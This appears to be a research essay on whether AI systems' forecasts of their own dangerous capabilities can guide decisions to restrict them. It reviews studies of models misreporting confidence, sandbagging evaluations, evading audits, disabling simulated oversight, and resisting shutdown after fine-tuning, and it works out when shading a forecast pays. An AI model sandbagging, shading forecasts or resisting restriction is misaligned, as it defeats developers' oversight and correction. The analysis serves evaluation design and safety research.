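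Existing studies have run a few of these checks, mostly on predictions of conduct. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' answers shifted in a flattering direction when the questions were about the models themselves. This shift could come from habit or strategy, but two of their other results fit habit better. When asked whether they would use a forbidden tool, the models almost always said no, and their answers did not correlate with what they did (0.00). When they had to say which of two situations was more likely to lead them to use it, the correlation rose to +0.21. So the models had some idea of which situations were risky that the direct question did not reveal, though it may have come only from general knowledge about AI systems.

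Blandfort and Pawar also ran a list experiment, a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. Respondents say how many statements on a list are true without saying which ones, and the researcher compares the average counts for lists with and without the embarrassing statement. This lets respondents safely admit what they would otherwise hide. The method produced no more admissions from the models than direct questions did, although the test had enough data to detect a difference. This is evidence against deliberate concealment, but it isn't decisive, because a model that understood the method could infer that the averages could still reveal what it was hiding.

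Training can also make a model worse at describing itself, even when it has no incentive to hide anything. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes fine-tuning that taught models to avoid certain ingredients in dishes. Compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but the models' score for listing the constraints when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. An auditor who saw only that these models followed a rule and failed to mention it might have suspected them of hiding it.

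A system's choices can also be used to check its forecasts of success. If it states a 45% chance of success but accepts bets that are worth taking only above 60%, its actual estimate is probably higher than the one it states. Barkan and colleagues found that models' choices in a contract experiment matched their stated confidence, and they take this as some evidence that models report their confidence reliably. However, the experiment did not penalise high forecasts.

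### A forecast with a fee attached

No published study seems to have tested what models forecast when a low forecast would spare them a restriction. The closest experiment gave the model an incentive to forecast high. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) puts a language model in the role of an agent that reports its confidence to a user. The user can do the task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay the agent a fee worth less than that effort. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails, so its only reason not to overstate its confidence is that the user may trust it less after a failure and not hire it again.

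The researchers told the model its true chance of success on each task, so ignorance could not explain a false report. The model still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It rarely understated its chances, reporting high confidence on 98.3% of the tasks it would probably complete. Its choices were also consistent with the payoffs it expected. When these differed between the two reports, it chose the report with the higher expected payoff 95.2% of the time.

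In a further test, the model estimated its own chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82.2% and its accuracy was 72.6%, so it was overconfident by about 10 points. In the game, it was overconfident by 19 points. Its ratings also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the gap between its average confidence on the two fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

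Suppose that, to avoid a restriction, a model gave falsely low forecasts as often as this one gave falsely high ones to earn a fee. If half the tasks were within its ability, it would give a low forecast for 56% of those and 98.3% of the others. Only 64% of its low forecasts would then be correct, compared with about 96% of its high ones. The developer could therefore believe a high forecast, which goes against the system's interest, but should put little weight on a low one.

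A user who knows exactly how a system misreports still can't recover the lost information. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, given the measured behaviour, a trusting user would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. A user who knew the agent's reporting rule and responded perfectly would recover only 29% of that loss. The rest can't be recovered because the agent gives the same report for some tasks it can do and some it can't.

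Their mathematical analysis of a two-round version of the game shows why trust alone can't keep reports honest. If the user believes every report is honest, she will treat a failure after a confident report as bad luck. The agent then faces no penalty for bluffing, so it has a reason to bluff. The same argument applies to restriction: if a developer believes every low forecast, it will attribute an unexpected success to an honest forecasting error, and the system will face no penalty for shading its forecast.

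The experiment shows that a model will distort its confidence for a reward described in its instructions. It doesn't show that models have such aims of their own. It also concerns present tasks, and the researchers give results for only one model.

### Underperforming on tests

There is more evidence on sandbagging than on false forecasts. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could selectively underperform when told to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, recounts that one prompt told the model to give a wrong answer whenever a right one might provide dangerous information.

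The critique also describes an experiment in which a model was given the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research. The prompt also warned that the model would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of its answers right. The model scored lower than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This reasoning is unusually good evidence that the model underperformed strategically, but the prompt had supplied both the goal and the reason a high score would obstruct it.

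More recently, *Propensities Please* (2026) changed what a model believed about the consequences of a high score. The tasks were ordinary data-analysis questions, but in one condition a note said that they were a proxy for dangerous capabilities and that evaluators would treat a high score as a sign that the model could sabotage research. With this note, the model underperformed on 43% of the questions. After training on synthetic documents that taught it that evaluators would penalise high performance, it underperformed on 96%. The method is meant to expose models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary models sandbag, but they show that a belief about consequences acquired in training can greatly change a model's test results.

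Auditors are not yet good at detecting this. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners gave a team of auditors five models, two of which had been trained to underperform under certain conditions. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could question the models and inspect their activations, but not train them. They classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had labeled all five honest.

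Removing the underperformance was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored full performance in both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards did not show that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer deciding whether to restrict a model mainly needs to know what it can do, whatever caused its earlier score. Full performance may be harder to restore in a model with goals of its own.

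A very low test score can sometimes show that a respondent is answering wrongly on purpose rather than out of ignorance. On questions with ten options, someone who knows nothing will be right about 10% of the time. To score 2%, a respondent must usually recognise the right answers and avoid them. Psychologists use this logic to identify people who feign memory loss. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried it on three small language models, giving them 500 questions in each of four subjects and telling them to underperform deliberately.

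None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, a Llama model, followed it, but chose options E or F in 58% of its answers, largely regardless of where the right answer was. When Cacioli instead asked the models to pick the least likely option, the first two scored as low as 2.4% and 3%. So they could recognise and avoid right answers, but the general instruction did not make them do so. A score below chance is therefore strong evidence that a model knows more than it shows, but a score above chance does not rule this out.

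A similar check might work for forecasts. If a model consistently gave higher chances of success to the tasks it went on to fail, its AUROC would be far below 0.5, which would suggest that it had some information about which tasks it can do. But the check would not detect a system that lowered all its forecasts by the same amount, because their order would stay the same.

### Aiming at a chosen score

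To get a particular score on a test, a system has to know which questions it can answer. Barkan and colleagues point out that overconfidence makes this difficult. Suppose a system can solve 60 of 100 questions but believes it can solve 90, and wants a score of 50. It picks 50 of those 90 at random, attempts them honestly and deliberately fails the rest. If all 60 solvable questions are among the 90, about two thirds of its attempts will succeed, and it will score about 33.

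In general, the score will be the target multiplied by the ratio of the number of items the system can solve to the number it thinks it can solve. A system that can solve every item can't be overconfident, so it would hit the target. Evaluators can therefore make the target harder to hit by including items the system can't solve. For current models, Barkan and colleagues expect the score to fall far short of the target and the shortfall to be probably detectable, for example because a strong model would score below much weaker ones.

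Shading a forecast is much easier, because a system that wants to report 50 only has to write "50". Self-knowledge matters if the developer later compares the forecast with a test score. The system will score 60 if it does its best and about 33 if it tries to match its forecast, and neither score fits the forecast well. However, ordinary forecasting errors are often larger than these gaps, so one mismatch would not prove that the system had shaded its forecast.

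Overconfidence can make a dishonest forecast accurate. If a system expects to score 90 but would actually score 60, subtracting 30 from its estimate makes its forecast exactly right. A developer who checked only accuracy would conclude that the forecast was honest. Training systems to forecast better would prevent this coincidence, but it would also make it easier for a system to hit a chosen score.

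### Statements, proof and promises

In Crawford and Sobel's economic model of "cheap talk" (1982), an informed party advises someone whose aims differ from its own, and making a statement brings the adviser no direct penalty or reward. The further apart the two parties' aims are, the less information the statements carry, until they carry none.

For example, suppose a system's chance of completing a dangerous task is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the system knows it. The developer wants a restriction if the expected chance is at least 0.6, but the system would accept one only if the chance is above 0.8. The developer can't trust an exact figure, because a system with a chance of 0.7 would report a lower one to avoid being restricted. The system can still credibly say whether its chance is above 0.8. If it says no, the developer's estimate is 0.4, the average of everything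 from 0 to 0.8, and there is no restriction. The forecast is useful, but it leaves the system unrestricted when its chance is between 0.6 and 0.8, where the developer would want a restriction.

A more cautious developer might restrict the system at an estimate of 0.3. With an estimate of 0.4, that developer would restrict the system regardless of its forecast, so the forecast would be useless. The forecast would also be useless to any developer if the system never accepted restriction, because the system would always give whichever forecast avoided it.

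Proof can solve this problem in some markets. Grossman and Milgrom independently showed in 1981 that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods, buyers should be suspicious of any seller who doesn't. The best sellers provide proof. Buyers then think less of the rest, so the next best provide it too, and so on until only the worst sellers are left, with nothing to gain from proof.

A system can prove that it has a skill by doing the task, but a system trying to avoid restriction would need to prove that it *can't* do something. A failed attempt can't establish that, especially since a capable system can fail on purpose. Elicitation can provide some evidence. If a model still fails after thorough training on good demonstrations, its low forecast becomes more believable, though never certain.

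A system that truthfully predicts a large gain in its own power gives its developer a reason to restrict it before the gain occurs. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes a similar problem between states, which sometimes fight even when a bargain would leave both better off. One reason is that a state growing stronger can't bind itself to keep the bargain once it no longer needs to, so its rival may prefer to attack while still ahead.

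Suppose that a restriction now would mean a loss of 10 for the developer, and that an unrestricted successor would cause a loss of 200 with probability q. The developer should restrict if q is above 5%, because the expected loss of 200q is then more than 10. The present system could promise that its successor will behave well, but this helps only if it lowers the developer's estimate of q, and the successor will have different weights and no obligation to keep the promise. The developer also has trouble making a credible promise. It could offer not to restrict a system that forecasts honestly, but if it then learned that q was 20%, it would do better to restrict the system anyway. A system that expected this would have a reason to withhold its forecast.

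Debs and Monteiro (2014) add that a rise in power usually results from investment, which a rival may not be able to see. If the rival could see the investment clearly, the threat of attack would often be enough to deter it. Preventive war becomes a danger when a rival suspects an investment that it can't confirm. Developers can see more than rival states can, because they choose the training and can inspect much of it. They depend on the system only for its opinion of what the training will achieve. Restriction also does far less harm than war and is easier to reverse, so a developer can restrict on weaker evidence. A truthful forecast is therefore more useful to the developer and more likely to get the system restricted.

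### Paying for accuracy

If a system can misreport its forecast without consequence, a developer might penalise inaccurate forecasts. If the penalty is based on the Brier score, as in the training for honest confidence, and accuracy is all that matters to the system, it does best by stating its true belief. If it believes its chance of success is p but reports r, its expected penalty is k(r − p)² higher than if it had reported p, where k sets the size of the penalty.

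Now suppose the developer restricts the system whenever r is at or above a threshold t, and that restriction costs the system c. For a belief below t, the truth is still best. For a belief at or above t, the truth costs c, while a report just below t avoids the restriction at a cost of about k(p − t)². Shading therefore pays whenever k(p − t)² < c, or

t ≤ p < t + √(c/k).

With k = 1, c = 0.04 and t = 0.5, the system misreports every belief from 0.5 up to 0.7.

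| Belief | Cost of the truth | Cost of reporting just under 0.5 | Better for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | – | Truth |
| 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.0025 | Shading |
| 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.0225 | Shading |
| 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Equal |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.09 | Truth |

A larger penalty narrows this range only slowly. Halving the range requires quadrupling k, so reducing it from 0.2 to 0.05 would take a penalty 16 times as large. No finite penalty removes the range, because near the threshold a tiny distortion of the forecast is enough to avoid restriction entirely.

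Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, prove the same result for incentives that push reports upwards. In their setting, several language-model agents propose contributions, and those with the highest reported confidence are selected. In tests with models, when selection was rewarded and accuracy was not, reported confidence rose by 0.218, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff. Adding a Brier penalty cut the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. The penalty removed most of the average distortion, but about half of the selection decisions that the agents could influence were still wrong for the reason given by the formula, which measuring calibration alone would not have shown.

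If the developer knows c and k, it can correct for shading by lowering the threshold. In the example, it could announce that it will restrict the system at any report of 0.3 or more. A system with a belief between 0.3 and 0.5 would report just under 0.3 and remain unrestricted. A system with a belief above 0.5 would lose more than 0.04 by shading to 0.3, so it would report its actual belief and be restricted. The decision would be right in both cases, though the forecasts would be badly calibrated.

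To make this correction, the developer has to know how much the system values its freedom (c). If c were 0.09 instead of 0.04, systems with beliefs from 0.5 to 0.6 would escape restriction. If c were 0.01, the developer would needlessly restrict systems with beliefs from 0.4 to 0.5. If c were above 0.25, no positive threshold would be low enough.

Another solution, which Zhou and colleagues take from Boutilier (2011), is to cancel the forecaster's stake in the decision. In their setting, the mechanism deducts the benefit of being selected. A developer would instead compensate the system for being restricted, so that its payoff depended only on accuracy. Zhou and colleagues gave models a tool that calculated the expected payoff of every possible report. With the Brier penalty alone, 75.3% of agents crossed the cutoff, compared with 2.1% when the stake was also cancelled.

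Compensation has to be almost exact, because if it falls short by only 0.0025 when k = 1, the system will still shade any belief up to 0.05 above the threshold. In the experiment, the researchers set the benefit, so they could deduct exactly that amount. It is unclear what would compensate a deployed system. Developers can give rewards during training, but a restriction may come months later, when the system no longer receives them.

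### When the decision prevents the test

The penalty also depends on somebody eventually observing the outcome. If high forecasts get the system restricted before it attempts the task, only low forecasts will receive a score.

Restricting a system that forecasts at least a 0.5 chance of success breaks its incentive for accuracy, and the direction of the distortion depends on whether the developer presents the score as a penalty or a reward. Suppose the system receives the squared error as a penalty if it makes the attempt, and a penalty of only 0.04 if the developer restricts it. A system that believes its chance of success is 0.4 expects a penalty of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24 if it reports honestly, so it would do better to claim 0.5 and accept the restriction. Suppose instead that the developer gives a reward of 1 minus the squared error for each attempt, and no reward if it restricts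 the system. Even a system certain of success would then do better to report just under 0.5, for a reward of about 0.75. The penalty therefore encourages exaggeration and the reward encourages shading, although the two schemes would be equivalent if every forecast received a score.

Researchers who study scoring rules for decisions, including Chen and colleagues (2014), have proposed a solution based on random choice. The decision maker must sometimes choose each option regardless of the forecast, with known probabilities, and give extra weight to the scores from unlikely choices. For example, a developer could leave one system in 20 unrestricted after a high forecast and multiply its score by 20. Each forecast would then have the same expected score as if the developer had observed every outcome, but individual scores would vary widely.

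Randomly leaving a dangerous system unrestricted would usually be unacceptable. However, a developer that restricts deployment can still test the system in a closed environment and score its forecasts about present tasks. The developer can also score some forecasts about latent capability by supplying the relevant tools or training. The system then has a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in the test. If the restriction stops the training of a successor, forecasts about that successor can't be tested.

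If a developer tests only the abilities for which a system gives a high forecast, the system can avoid scrutiny by giving a low one. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines this incentive for models' explanations of their answers. Models that could see the expected payoffs overwhelmingly chose to leave factors out when the chance of an audit depended on their report, and to report truthfully when it did not. In a simulation of ideal strategic behaviour, truthful reporting was the best choice in 98.4% of cases if the rule guaranteed at least a 10% chance of an audit regardless of the report. By analogy, a developer should also test some randomly chosen abilities with low forecasts.

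The same models told the truth much less often when they had to infer the incentives from a description of the audit rule. This weakness at inferring incentives would make current models less likely to discover on their own that a lie would benefit them. It also means a well-designed penalty may not produce honest forecasts unless the developer explains the incentives.

### Does the system mind being restricted?

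The preceding argument assumes that the system acts as though it cares about being restricted. If the system loses nothing by being restricted, c is zero and it has no incentive to shade its forecast.

An ordinary task could lead a system to shade its forecast, because an agent with a goal may treat a restriction as an obstacle even if it has no preference about its own future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory cases in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. These were fairly simple examples from artificial settings. The mathematics model that underperformed to secure its deployment also had a goal from its instructions.

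A system might also value its own continuation. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) studied how such a preference can arise by fine-tuning five open models on short dialogues stating what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or the running process. An independent model checked that the dialogues contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements. The researchers then described to each model a plan to end one feature of its deployment and asked whether the model approved.

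| What the model learned "I" refers to | Increase in rejecting a plan to end it |
|---|---|
| Its weights | 45 points |
| The running process | 52 points |
| Its family of models | 27 points |
| Its goal | 8 points |
| Its preferences | 24 points |

The models did not become more resistant to change in general. Their rejection rates for plans affecting the other features fell in 14 of 20 comparisons. Before this training, they were far from consistently self-protective. They approved 47% of proposals to shut down their deployment, delete its parameters and hand the work to an identical one, and 58% if the replacement was an unrelated model. The experiment measured choices in written scenarios, not actions. None of the plans limited tools or access, and a model that rejects the deletion of its weights might still be indifferent to losing its internet connection.

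AI systems' forecasts of their own abilities show little sign of shading. Most of the errors have been overestimates, whereas a system trying to avoid restriction would underestimate its abilities. But those forecasts mainly concerned harmless questions and programming tasks, where a high forecast carried no penalty, so they are weak evidence of how a model would answer if it expected to be restricted.

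Developers also look for signs of strategy in what models write. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic thinks a model that sandbagged would probably mention it at some point in its reasoning, but thezvi objects that this may stop being true just when it matters most. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

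The experiment by Hao and Ho suggests that c results partly from training. Their models acquired new objections to being changed after training on 1,200 dialogues that never mentioned such objections. A developer could therefore unintentionally alter a system's stake in its own forecasts, and a correction based on an earlier estimate of c would no longer work.

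## Would a self-forecast improve a decision to restrict a system?

A forecast can improve a decision only if some possible answer would change that decision. This holds even if the system has no stake in the answer and reports honestly. An expensive test that could change the decision can therefore be worth paying for, even when a free forecast is useless.

### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has crossed a dangerous threshold. If it has, leaving it unrestricted would cause a loss of 100. Restricting it would cause a loss of 20 either way. The developer should restrict the model if the chance of a crossing is above 20%, because the expected loss from leaving it unrestricted is then more than 20. At 10%, that expected loss is only 10, so the developer leaves the model unrestricted.

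The developer now asks the model whether it has crossed the threshold. Suppose models answer yes 60% of the time when they have crossed it and 45% of the time when they haven't. These rates give an AUROC of 0.575, which is within the range measured for coding agents. Of 1,000 models in this position, 100 have crossed and 60 of those answer yes, but so do 405 of the other 900. A yes raises the chance that the model has crossed to 12.9% (60/465), and a no lowers it to 7.5% (40/535). Both are below 20%, so the developer leaves the model unrestricted whatever it answers.

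Suppose a test detects 90% of crossings and gives a false alarm for 10% of the models that haven't crossed. A positive result raises the chance of a crossing to 50% and a negative one lowers it to 1.2%, so the developer restricts only after a positive result. The average loss is then 3.6 from restrictions and 1 from missed crossings, for a total of 4.6 instead of 10. Unlike the self-forecast, which is worth nothing, the test is worth up to 5.4.

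| Source | Chance after a yes | Chance after a no | Starting chances at which it can change the decision | Value at a starting chance of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-forecast | 12.9% | 7.5% | 15.8% to 25.6% | 0 |
| Test | 50% | 1.2% | 2.7% to 69.2% | 5.4 |

The self-forecast has some value when the developer is close to undecided. At a starting chance of 20%, it is worth 2.4, compared with 12.8 for the test.

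The example assumes that models judge their dangerous capabilities about as well as they judge their chances on coding tasks, and nobody has shown this. The coding results also measure how well a model ranks many tasks by its current chance of success, whereas the developer wants to know whether the model crosses one threshold, and that may depend on latent capability.

A yes-or-no answer also leaves out the model's degree of confidence. If a model assigned near-certainty to having crossed the threshold in 10% of the cases where it had and in only 2% of the cases where it hadn't, that forecast would raise the probability of a crossing from 10% to 36% and justify a restriction. But the developer would need a long record of forecasts to learn how reliable such a rare answer is.

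If the models' errors were independent, asking more models would help, and five yes answers would raise the chance to about 32%. But when the models in the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues agreed, they were usually wrong, so five yes answers may be little more informative than one.

### Predictions made without asking the system

A developer who can't afford to run every test can also estimate a model's results from those of other models. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. These scores covered less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so they built a statistical predictor, BenchPress, to estimate the rest.

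BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100. Its prediction starts from the overall average, then adjusts for how strong the model is and how easy the benchmark is. A final correction uses two numbers for the model and two for the benchmark. Two of each are enough because the scores are so closely related that two factors explained over 90% of the variation among models that had all taken the same benchmarks. The first factor is roughly general capability, and the second separates fields such as coding and competition mathematics.

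When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 percentage points. They also tested 27 models as if each had just been released, using only data from earlier models and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The last figure understates the error because the known scores count as predictions with no error. For a model with 25 public scores, ten of the 25 errors would be zero by definition, and the median would be the third-smallest of the other 15. The figure for five known scores is less affected.

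Self-forecasts of the same kind of quantity have been much less accurate than BenchPress's predictions. In the terminal-task study, every model overestimated its average success rate by at least 13 percentage points. The two studies used different models and tasks. BenchPress also had some of each model's real scores to work from, but a developer usually has such scores too.

A language model can also predict another model's score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the results of five similar models and asked it to predict the missing score. Its median error was 3.50 points when it could see the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.70 when it couldn't. Much of its advantage therefore came from what it already knew about those models and benchmarks.

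These predictions are accurate enough to show which tests can wait. If a benchmark score of 80 would lead to a restriction, a predicted score of 50 makes the test less urgent, while a predicted 77 means that somebody should run it. Even a low prediction can be badly wrong, because a few of the errors are far larger than the median. The method also needs other models' scores on the same benchmark, and it predicts scores only under ordinary test conditions. It can't predict what a model would do with better tools, or whether the model could devise a new kind of attack that no benchmark measures.

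If a test hasn't been built yet, a forecaster may have only a description of it. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) compiled 2,290 descriptions of tasks and test conditions from research papers, with the dataset names and results removed. Language models then used the descriptions to predict the scores that GPT-4 or GPT-4o had achieved. On papers from 2025, GPT-5's average error was 14.8 points, compared with 23.0 for always predicting the average score. In a small pilot, seven doctoral students made 140 predictions with an average error of 19.6 points, and GPT-5 did better on the same items.

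An error of 15 points is too large for most decisions about a threshold. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two subsets of a dataset would be harder, especially when the real difference was large. Park and colleagues suggest using such predictions to decide which benchmarks to build first. A developer could prioritize tests of dangerous capabilities in the same way, without using predictions from the system that might be restricted.

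### Extrapolating the trend

Neither method predicts when a future model will cross a threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, which makes it possible to extrapolate. A model of capability C scores 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. A trend in C can continue after models have reached the top score on older benchmarks.

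The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. If that rate continued for three more years, systems in October 2028 could complete tasks that take people about 17 weeks. The 95% interval is already 2.6 to 30 weeks without allowing for a change in the trend. An extrapolation made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. The researchers chose that date as a hard case.

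They also tested whether the index could detect an acceleration in progress. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but on average it also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations with no change. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a developer who initially saw a 10% chance that one was under way should raise that estimate to only about 23% after an alarm. The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look further.

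The public data behind such trends have serious gaps. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the evidence on 62 selected systems up to 12 August 2026. Predicting capability from computing power requires figures for both from the same systems. Only seven systems had both an estimate of training computation and a time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Most closed systems lacked a computation estimate, and all 35 systems with downloadable weights lacked a METR time horizon.

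Changes in the tests can also be mistaken for changes in the models. METR revised its time-horizon test, and seven systems have results from both versions. For these systems, a doubling under the old version corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase under the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting for this would exaggerate progress. Because 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit came from METR's programme, an error in its methods could affect most of the record. These proportions apply only to the systems that Costa selected, which are not a complete census.

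Outside predictors are therefore strongest for present tasks, where a developer can check them against many known scores. For future capabilities, they share some weaknesses with models' own forecasts, such as tending to be late when progress speeds up. But outsiders can inspect the data and formula behind a trend, and the trend has no stake in the result.

### What restriction decisions rest on now

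Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how one developer makes these decisions. The two products are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic draws on automated tests, trials of how much the model helps people, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from it, and assessments by outside organisations. It also examines several versions saved during training to see how the model's capabilities developed. In its account of the decisions on chemical and biological weapons and on AI research, Anthropic does not use the model's forecast of its own abilities.

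The lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, CB-1, covers significant help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons. Mythos 5.1 passed the level Anthropic considers notable on two long virology tasks and a set of virology questions, but not on a test of evading DNA order screening. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold and applied the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI took a similarly precautionary approach in August, when it found that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

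Under a precautionary rule, a developer needs evidence strong enough to justify not restricting a system. Suppose that a missed crossing in the worked example would cause a loss of 400 instead of 100. The developer should then restrict whenever the chance of a crossing is above 5%. It would restrict at the starting chance of 10%, and it would still restrict after the model answered no, since that answer lowers the chance only to 7.5%. A negative test result would lower the chance to 1.2% and allow the developer to lift the restriction. A weak forecast is therefore less likely to justify lifting a restriction when the developer is more cautious.

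For the higher threshold, CB-2, Anthropic relied heavily on expert judgement to assess whether the model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. Experts found that it seldom had new ideas and often made mistakes that only a specialist would notice, so Anthropic decided that it had not crossed the threshold. The experts sometimes disagreed, as when two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and a third gave it zero out of four. Despite deciding that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic extended its safeguards to some legitimate biology research that could also be used for harm.

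The main evidence about the model's ability to do AI research came from Anthropic's staff, who had used it extensively in their everyday work and did not think it was close to replacing them, especially the senior researchers. Anthropic also thinks a model able to replace its staff would score at least 85% on an internal test of diagnosing real engineering problems, and this model had scored lower. METR reviewed 212 benchmark scores, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and ran three evaluations of its own. It judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks.

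People's reports about AI also need checking. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive, but METR suspects this was too high. Anthropic itself estimated that overall progress had less than doubled in speed.

Anthropic's formal assessments already predict a model's capabilities partly from other models' results. In its reports on individual models, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had not crossed the higher thresholds partly because Claude Opus 5.5 was more capable on most tests and had not crossed them either. On Anthropic's capability index, Sonnet scored 167.93 and Opus 169.12. This 1.19-point gap is small compared with the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 on a version of the same index, which was about 11 points wide. For biology, Anthropic ran only automated tests on the smaller Claude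 Haiku 5.5, because it was well behind the most capable models.

This kind of inference can miss an unusual strength. Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on one part of a test about predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it was weaker in biology overall. Anthropic found this exception by running the test. A self-forecast would be especially useful if it could identify such exceptions, but the model would need knowledge specific to itself, which experiments have mostly failed to find.

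Researchers also want evaluations that don't depend on a model's honesty. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from developers, universities, governments and civil society, calls for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested and may understate its harmful abilities. It also calls for studies of how much AI helps would-be attackers, and for practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

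### Uses that need less accuracy

A self-forecast that is too weak to justify a restriction might still help testers decide what to test. Suppose they have a list of 100 dangerous abilities, of which the model has ten, and can afford to test 20. If they chose at random, they would include two of the ten on average. If they chose only from the abilities for which the model answered yes, they would include about 2.6, assuming the accuracy in the worked example. That is a useful gain for a few minutes of computing. But the self-forecast should be compared with another predictor that takes little computing, since a different model reading the same list might rank the abilities just as well.

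A model could also suggest abilities the testers hadn't listed. The suggestion doesn't have to be reliable if it comes with a method the testers can try. The biology experts' experience with Mythos 5.1 is discouraging, because the model tended to settle on the same design however they phrased the request. But a single unexpected and correct suggestion could make up for many useless ones.

A high forecast deserves particular attention when it goes against the system's interest. Models sometimes volunteer unflattering information. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 records of training sessions in which Claude had hidden changes to code from an automated grader, and asked it to summarise the work. It mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time without being asked about them directly. But those admissions concerned recorded events, and a forecast can be sincere and still be wrong. Models often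 overestimate their chances on software tasks, so a claim against interest is a good reason to investigate but not enough to justify a restriction.

Developers already run the tests, which may be the best reason to start collecting self-forecasts. Asking the model for a forecast before each test would gradually show whether the accuracy measured on coding tasks extends to dangerous capabilities. ExploitBench, one of the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic used, would suit this well. In it, a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The test divides each attempt into 16 steps, from causing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.80 steps per attempt. If the model estimated its chance of completing each step beforehand, one round of testing would produce 656 forecasts to score.

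ExploitBench could also test forecasts of latent capability. Anthropic ran it under two conditions: a single uninterrupted attempt, and one in which the software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early. A model that could predict the difference in results would be forecasting the effect of better elicitation.

Researchers would need roughly 230 successes and 230 failures to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an AUROC of 0.575 from guessing. The steps of one exploit also depend on one another, so 656 forecasts contain less information than 656 independent ones would.

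### A rule that works in one direction

These uses suggest a simple policy of adding a test when a self-forecast is high, but never cancelling a test or removing a safeguard because one is low. This policy allows for both overconfidence and dishonesty, but it requires extra testing.

The value of a self-forecast depends on how much the test costs. In the worked example, when the chance p of a crossing is below 20%, the developer's expected loss without a test is 100p. With a test, the expected loss is 20 × (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)) from restrictions plus 10p from missed crossings. The test therefore saves 74p − 2, which is 5.4 at the starting chance of 10%, about 7.5 if the model's forecast is yes and about 3.5 if it is no.

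| Price of the test | Plan without a self-forecast | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | Test | Test | Test |
| 3.5 to 5.4 | Test | Test | Skip, if the developer trusts the answer |
| 5.4 to 7.5 | Skip | Test | Skip |
| Above 7.5 | Skip | Skip | Skip |

The self-forecast doesn't affect whether the developer should run a cheap test, which is worth running anyway, or a very expensive one. Under the one-way rule, it matters only when the test costs between 5.4 and 7.5. Even then, the forecast is worth at most 1, a small fraction of what the test itself can save.

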